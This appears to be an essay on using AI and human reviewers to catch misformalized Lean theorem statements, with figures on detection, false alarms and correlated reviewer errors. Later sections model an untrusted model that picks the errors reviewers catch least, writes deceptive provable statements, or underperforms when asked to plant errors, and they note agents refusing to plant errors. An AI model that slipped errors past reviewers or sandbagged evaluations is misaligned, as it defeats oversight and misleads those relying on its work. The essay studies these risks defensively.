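| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 58% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.8% | 97% | 1.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 caught nearly every error by flagging nearly every statement. This isn't visible in the paper's headline score, F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. DeepSeek's F1 is 0.858, the same as GPT-5.2's and slightly higher than GPT-5.3-Codex's. Three-quarters of the test statements contain a planted error, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.855.

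GPT-5.2 raised false alarms on 58 per cent of faithful statements here, but on about 8 per cent of those written by the agent in *Beyond Compilation*. The two studies used different statements and different instructions. In one study the model had to ignore small discrepancies, and in the other it had a list of error types to choose from. A detection rate or false alarm rate therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and a project that changes the instructions should measure both rates again.

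Some of the alarms counted as false may also be correct. Wang and colleagues left out miniF2F and ProofNet because they contain known errors, but a third of their supposedly faithful statements come from FormalMATH, ProverBench and CombiBench. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found misformalizations in all three.

The planted errors didn't have to leave the statement provable. One removes a pair of parentheses from an algebraic identity, which makes it false. Another takes a theorem that a number is a prime power if and only if it has a certain form, and keeps only one direction. The result is weaker but still true, so a kernel would accept a proof of it. Two of the ten most common error types weaken a statement by definition (weakened quantifiers and unnecessary hypotheses), and they make up about 12 per cent of the planted errors. Wang and colleagues report detection only for all types combined,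 so we can't tell whether models are better or worse at catching errors that leave the statement provable.

Models were less good at saying where the error was. GPT-5.2 flagged 90 per cent of the altered statements but pointed to the right place in only about 61 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 85 and about 72. (The localization figures are estimates, because the published scores also count a correct answer of "no error".)

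The researchers also tested the models on ConsistencyCheck, a set of naturally occurring errors labelled by experts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 49 per cent of these, but its false alarm rate also fell, to roughly 2 per cent, and its *d′* rose slightly, to about 2.0. It could still tell faithful statements from unfaithful ones, but it flagged statements much less readily. GPT-5.2 still caught 87 per cent of the errors, with false alarms on about 36 per cent of the faithful statements.

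A model that learns from one kind of planted error may miss others. FormalAlign, an earlier checker, learned from statements altered by fixed rules, such as changing a constant or an exponent. Wang and colleagues trained a model on alterations of this kind, and it caught 5.3 per cent of the errors that Claude had planted. Their own model had an advantage in this comparison because it had also trained on errors planted by Claude. Still, a reviewer can evidently learn to recognize one set of edits without learning to compare meanings.

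### When the author is stronger than the reviewer

A trusted model will often have to review work by a more capable one. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 graded translations by two models released after it, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed these rejections and concluded that only four were translation errors. Opus was partly judging its own work, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on either reviewer. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 rejected one model's translation and accepted an essentially identical one from the other model. Lean proved nine of these pairs equivalent. One pair matched word for word, and GPT-5.2 scored one copy 10 and the other 2.

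In another 20 cases, GPT-5.2 had flagged an unusual but equivalent way of writing the statement. In nine, its reason was mathematically wrong. For instance, one review described a product of two swaps as the inverse of the permutation it actually equals.

Having GPT-5.2 grade every rejected translation five more times helped little. Of the 50 that the review had cleared, 37 stayed rejected, and two of the four real errors passed on a majority vote. Supplying the Mathlib definitions that a statement uses did not help either. Of 16 earlier rejections that people had judged faithful, GPT-5.2 accepted the same eight with or without the definitions.

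Someone following up these flags would have had to read 54 statements to find four errors. That is a lot of work for a large project, though not for a single important theorem. More seriously, nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 accepted, so its detection rate for stronger authors is unknown.

### Do two reviewers catch more than one?

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70 per cent of errors, and someone investigates whatever either of them flags. If they miss errors independently, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If they always miss the same ones, they miss 30 per cent together and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, the joint miss rate is

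0.3² + *ρ* × 0.3 × 0.7

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5 per cent. Four independent reviewers would miss less than 1 per cent, but four with identical blind spots would still miss 30. False alarms add up too. Two reviewers who each wrongly flag 10 per cent of faithful statements will together flag 19 per cent if their mistakes are independent.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini seem to be closer to the bad case. Across all the systems in *Beyond Compilation*, Gemini accepted 98.7 per cent of the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted. This doesn't prove that they share blind spots, because most of those statements were probably faithful. The human labels are more informative:

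| | GPT-5.2 alone | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle: errors caught | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Aristotle: faithful statements rejected | 1 of 47 | 3 of 47 |
| Agent: errors caught | 53 of about 60 | 54 of about 60 |
| Agent: faithful statements rejected | 11 of about 138 | 13 of about 138 |

Adding Gemini caught only one more error and raised four more false alarms, partly because Gemini is more lenient. It rejected only 40 of the agent's translations, at least two of them faithful, so it caught at most 38 of the roughly 60 errors. But a reviewer that caught 38 of 60 should have found about four of the seven errors GPT-5.2 missed, if its misses were independent of GPT-5.2's. There are too few errors to measure the overlap precisely. The paper warns that agreement between the two judges is not independent confirmation, and cites two 2025 studies on correlated errors between language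 models.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues write that adding a second model "significantly improves accuracy" in their Faithfulness Judge, because a single model may struggle to evaluate itself. That could be true of their system, which also varies the method, since a model reading a back-translation may notice different things from a model reading the code. But using models from two companies does not guarantee independence.

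How reviewers settle their disagreements also matters. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed rejected translations, Opus went first and could run Lean. GPT-6.1 Sol read Opus's review, gave its own verdict and then ruled on any dispute about whether there was an error. The researchers tested this process on 69 translations that people had already labelled, 57 of them as unfaithful.

| Rule | Errors found | Faithful statements flagged |
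|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 46 of 57 | 4 of 12 |
| Both, with GPT-6.1 Sol deciding disputes | 47 of 57 | 4 of 12 |
| A flag from either | 54 of 57 | 7 of 12 |

In seven cases, Opus had found a real error and GPT-6.1 Sol overruled it. The discussion removed almost all the benefit of the second reviewer. GPT-6.1 Sol was deciding disputes about its own verdicts, and it kept its earlier verdict in 27 of 28 discussions across all the runs. An arbiter that hadn't already given a verdict might do better, but it could still dismiss correct objections. For a theorem that people will rely on, it would be safer to have a person examine every flag from any reviewer.

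GPT-5.2 had already rejected all 69 translations and the reviewers saw its reasons, so these rates are not typical of ordinary reviewing. The 12 faithful translations looked unusually suspicious, which probably raised the false alarm rates.

### Adding a person

People and models sometimes miss different errors. In two cases in *Beyond Compilation*, the models rejected a statement that the human majority accepted, and Lean showed that the models were right. One statement left out the condition *a* ≤ *b*. The other required a group to have the same structure as something that cannot be a group. But with `HasSum`, both models and two of the three people missed the same extra hypothesis.

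A person adds less if they simply follow the model. Developers in the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues kept most of GPT-4's comments, although many of those comments may have been worth keeping. In *Beyond Compilation*, the three people judging Aristotle's translations didn't see the panel's grades. Two of them reported a little help from AI models, and they agreed with the panel on 88 and 95 per cent of the translations they scored. The third, who reported no such help, agreed on 74 per cent. The first two also co-wrote the paper, and three people are too few to show that AI assistance caused the difference.

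If a model reads every statement and a person reads only the ones it flags, the process can't catch more errors than the model does, because the person never sees the errors the model misses. If there are few enough statements, the person should read all of them before opening the model's report.

An experiment could directly measure how much reviewers defer to a model. Some reviewers would see an altered statement with a model's verdict that it is faithful, and others would see the same statement with no verdict. If the first group caught fewer errors, the difference would show how many more errors reviewers miss when the model wrongly approves a statement. The experimenters could also attach correct warnings to other altered statements, to see whether the model helps reviewers catch more errors than it causes them to miss.

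## Does a rate measured on planted errors hold against a model that chooses its errors?

A detection rate measures how well reviewers catch errors like the ones in the test. An untrusted model that knows which errors reviewers tend to miss can submit only those, and reviewers will catch them at a lower rate than the test measured. Reviewers may also do worse because errors are rarer in ordinary work than in a test. But a deceptive statement still needs a valid proof, and a model that keeps trying will probably get caught eventually.

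### The weakest kind of error

Suppose reviewers catch four kinds of error 95, 90, 80 and 30 per cent of the time. If a test contains equal numbers of each, the overall detection rate is about 74 per cent. If a model can identify the kind reviewers catch least often and plants only that kind, the rate falls to 30 per cent. Reviewers then miss 70 errors in 100 instead of 26, even though they read just as carefully. A model that has to guess may choose badly, but a project can't count on that. Of these rates, only the lowest is a guaranteed minimum whichever of the four kinds the model picks.

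In real tests, detection rates have differed between types of error, though not always by much. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker looked for 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into AI papers. It found 67 per cent of the mistakes in formulas and 54 per cent of those in cross-references, a gap that could be due to chance because there were so few mistakes of each kind. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, planted wrong figures in financial briefs and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check them against company filings. The model corrected 89 per cent of the figures taken from the wrong company, but 44 to 67 per cent of each of the other kinds, such as figures with two digits swapped.

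In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The missing starting rule in `Reachable` is also an omission.

Human reviewers may have different weaknesses from LLM reviewers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, finding a quarter to a third of each. A project therefore needs to test each reviewer separately to find which kind of error that reviewer catches least often.

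A second reviewer with different weaknesses can help a great deal. Suppose the second reviewer catches 70 per cent of every kind of error, a lower average than the first reviewer's 74 per cent. If the two miss errors independently, together they catch 79 per cent of the kind the first reviewer is worst at, up from 30 per cent.

Errors of the same kind also vary in subtlety. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that three of the stronger systems caught 57 to 73 per cent of the subtlest errors inserted into scientific papers, and that detection usually rose as the errors became more blatant. A reviewer's overall detection rate for "missing hypotheses" could therefore be much higher than its rate for the subtle ones.

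The lowest catch rate for any kind of error is harder to measure than the average rate because each kind appears in only some of the trials. If reviewers catch 3 of 10 errors of the kind they miss most often, the Wilson interval runs from 11 to 60 per cent. If they catch 30 of 100, it runs from 22 to 40 per cent.

Picking out the lowest rate after the test also makes reviewers look worse than they are. If their true catch rate were 80 per cent for each of the four kinds, and the test had ten errors of each, the lowest of the four measured rates would average about 67 per cent by chance. Experimenters can avoid this by using one round to find the weakest kind and a second round, with new errors, to measure it.

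Reviewers would have to catch 59 planted errors of a given kind in a row before we could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of that kind. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 in a row. Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant have no measured miss rate.

### When errors are rare

Half of the statements in a test may contain an error, so reviewers expect to find some. In ordinary work errors may be much rarer, and people often miss rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for targets in pictures somewhat like those a baggage screener sees. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

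Fleck and Mitroff found a similar effect in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), but also a way to reduce it. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects in pictures. The half who could not change their answers missed 10 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 31 per cent when one in fifty did. The others could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed 4 and 10 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the misses were therefore hasty key presses by people who noticed the tool a moment too late. Answers took less than three seconds on average. Someone who spends 15 minutes on a theorem statement can reread it, so such haste should matter much less.

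Mammogram reading is closer to careful review. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. With these added, about one mammogram in a hundred showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent.

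The false alarm rate was 27 per cent in the laboratory and 20 per cent in the clinic. These figures give a *d′* of about 1.8 and 1.4 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists may mainly have been more willing to flag a case when cancers were common. They also knew in the laboratory that they were in an experiment, so the rarity of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings.

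Some studies have found no effect of rarity on miss rates. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices did not miss more lesions when the lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy. In *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) asked people to pick out fraudulent messages among real emails. Miss rates did not differ significantly when the share of fraudulent messages varied between 1 and 20 per cent.

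We should be careful about applying these percentages to theorem statements. A tool in a picture is easy to recognize once someone looks at it, but a reader can look straight at a misformalization and not notice it. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* describes a similar difference in ordinary text, where readers catch spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning, which they can find only by connecting several words or sentences. Still, some causes of missed targets could affect readers too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention, and a reviewer's mind can easily wander after forty correct definitions.

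Expecting few errors can also lead a reviewer to check less. In one of Lijo's trials, 30 per cent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewing model was given this rate, it let no wrong figures through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3 per cent, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. The model corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the missed errors all came from checking less. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified did not solve the problem. The instructions also set a penalty for each check and each missed error, so the model's choice was reasonable given the false rate. A project could avoid this problem by fixing in advance how much reviewers must check, whatever they believe about the author.

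Testing people at realistic error rates would take a lot of time. If one statement in a hundred contains an error, reviewers have to read 1,000 statements to see ten errors, which takes 250 hours at 15 minutes per statement.

Experimenters could instead add occasional planted errors to ordinary work, as airports insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students found more rare targets when the experimenters mixed in extra ones and gave feedback on them. But when students had to look for two shapes and the extra targets were all of one shape, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at items resembling the shape that had appeared most often, and did not inspect more of each picture, which may explain this. If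 a project planted only missing hypotheses, its reviewers might likewise get better at spotting those but no better at spotting wrong definitions.

### When the planter doesn't do its best

Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that AI models found them too easily for the test to be useful. It took several more rounds to produce harder ones. If Litvak had stopped after the first round, the models would have looked far better at finding errors than they were.

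A planting model weaker than the one reviewers will face may be unable to write the errors that matter. A more capable model may refuse to plant errors, as the agents did before the Zero-Trust evaluation switched to a fixed catalogue. If the model refuses mostly the harder cases and the experimenters leave these out, the remaining errors will be too easy to catch.

A model that takes part but plants errors it expects reviewers to catch is harder to deal with, because the high detection rate would look just like good reviewing. Experimenters can compare the model's errors with those of skilled people and other models, and report how many requests it refused. They can also check whether the detection rate keeps falling as the model gets more time and feedback. If the rate is still falling in the last round, experimenters have not yet found its lowest value. If it has levelled off, the model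 may have reached its limit or stopped trying.

All these problems make the measured detection rate higher than it would be against a model trying to get errors past reviewers. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) uses a "refuter", an AI agent that tries to show that proposed statements are false or vacuous, and similarly warns that the agent's failure to find a counterexample is not evidence that a statement is true.

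### What a deceptive statement has to survive

A catalogue of errors may also exaggerate the danger, because a deceptive model can't use just any subtle error. The altered statement needs a valid proof, it has to look useful, and later work that relies on it mustn't expose the fault. Suppose the kind of error that reviewers catch 30 per cent of the time always makes a statement false. The kernel would reject any proof of such a statement, so the lowest rate that matters would be 80 per cent.

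*AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI to formalize statistical learning theory in Lean, offers some support for this view. Three false statements survived several rounds of checking by the AI. The AI kept failing to prove them, and a person eventually found counterexamples. The project now recommends rechecking a statement whenever its proof remains stuck. That rule would miss a statement that is too weak, because such a statement is usually easier to prove than the intended one.

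Later work can expose a weak statement just as a test theorem can, for example when someone tries to apply `policy_safe` to the initial state. In a library where theorems depend on one another, people constantly try to apply existing theorems.

However, people may never build on a safety theorem. A developer might read it, decide that the policy is safe and deploy the agent. Work that leads up to a theorem doesn't necessarily test it either. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system with a separate reviewer for main theorems, because AI agents can go on proving lemmas for a misstated theorem, and all of that work is wasted. Later use therefore protects a shared library better than a one-off safety claim, and even in a library, people may rely on a result before anyone discovers the error.

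### Ten attempts

If reviewers catch 95 per cent of errors and each attempt is independent, a model that makes ten attempts has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one error past them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But reviewers are almost certain to catch at least one of the ten, so the value of the review depends on what happens after they catch an error.

If a catch leads only to a rejection, the model can try again. If the project stops accepting the model's work after the first catch, an error gets through only if reviewers miss the first one, which has a 5 per cent chance. The second column of figures shows how much worse the odds are for the kind of error reviewers catch least often.

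| Outcome over ten attempts | 95% detection | 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| At least one error gets through if attempts continue | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Reviewers catch at least one error | Almost 100% | 97% |
| At least one error gets through before the first catch | 5% | 70% |
| Average number that get through before the first catch | 0.05 | 2.3 |

A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of errors will, on average, miss two or three before catching one. Stopping the model at that point doesn't remove the missed errors, so someone also has to recheck its earlier work. A different reviewer should do this, since the first may miss the same errors again.

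A catch doesn't prove deception, however. With an accidental error rate of 4 per cent, about what the experts found in *Paper2Lean*, and 95 per cent detection, an honest model would have about a 32 per cent chance of being caught at least once in ten submissions. Banning every model after one catch would therefore exclude many honest ones, but treating every catch as an accident would let a deceptive model keep trying. After a catch, a project could hold the model's new submissions until someone has rechecked the old ones, and ban the model only if a pattern emerges.

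### Consent and clean-up

The Linux "hypocrite commits" study was a planted-error test run without the reviewers' agreement. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers used false identities to send five patches, or proposed code changes, to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for a study of whether faulty patches could get past review. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches into kernel* reports that none of the buggy code reached the main version of Linux. Five patches are too few to give a useful detection rate.

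The experiment caused more disruption in April 2021, when new patches from the university made developers think it had resumed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier ones again. The university had submitted nearly 400 since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*.

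In a letter quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, the researchers apologized for wasting the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission". Their secret test had also made reviewers suspicious of honest work. The developer Pavel Machek (2021) pointed out in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* that the 2021 patches had not been part of a deception, yet colleagues were still accusing the university of "bad faith" in late April. He asked whether they owed the university an apology too.

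The list of patches to recheck was incomplete. On 9 May, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* added four patches that a visiting student had sent from another email account.

Reviewers can consent to a test without being told which errors are planted. The radiologists in the mammogram study had agreed in writing to take part, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study, but they weren't told which cases were inserted. None reported recognizing one during ordinary screening. Evans and colleagues used fictitious patient names and kept the readings out of the official records. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on an inserted case, the team revealed that it was part of the study.

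Theorem reviewers could similarly agree to receive some statements with planted errors over the next few months. The experimenters would keep these statements in a separate copy of the library and record every change. At the end they would have to withdraw all of them, especially those the reviewers approved, since other people might use them. A planted vacuous theorem left in the library would still compile, and later proofs could depend on it.
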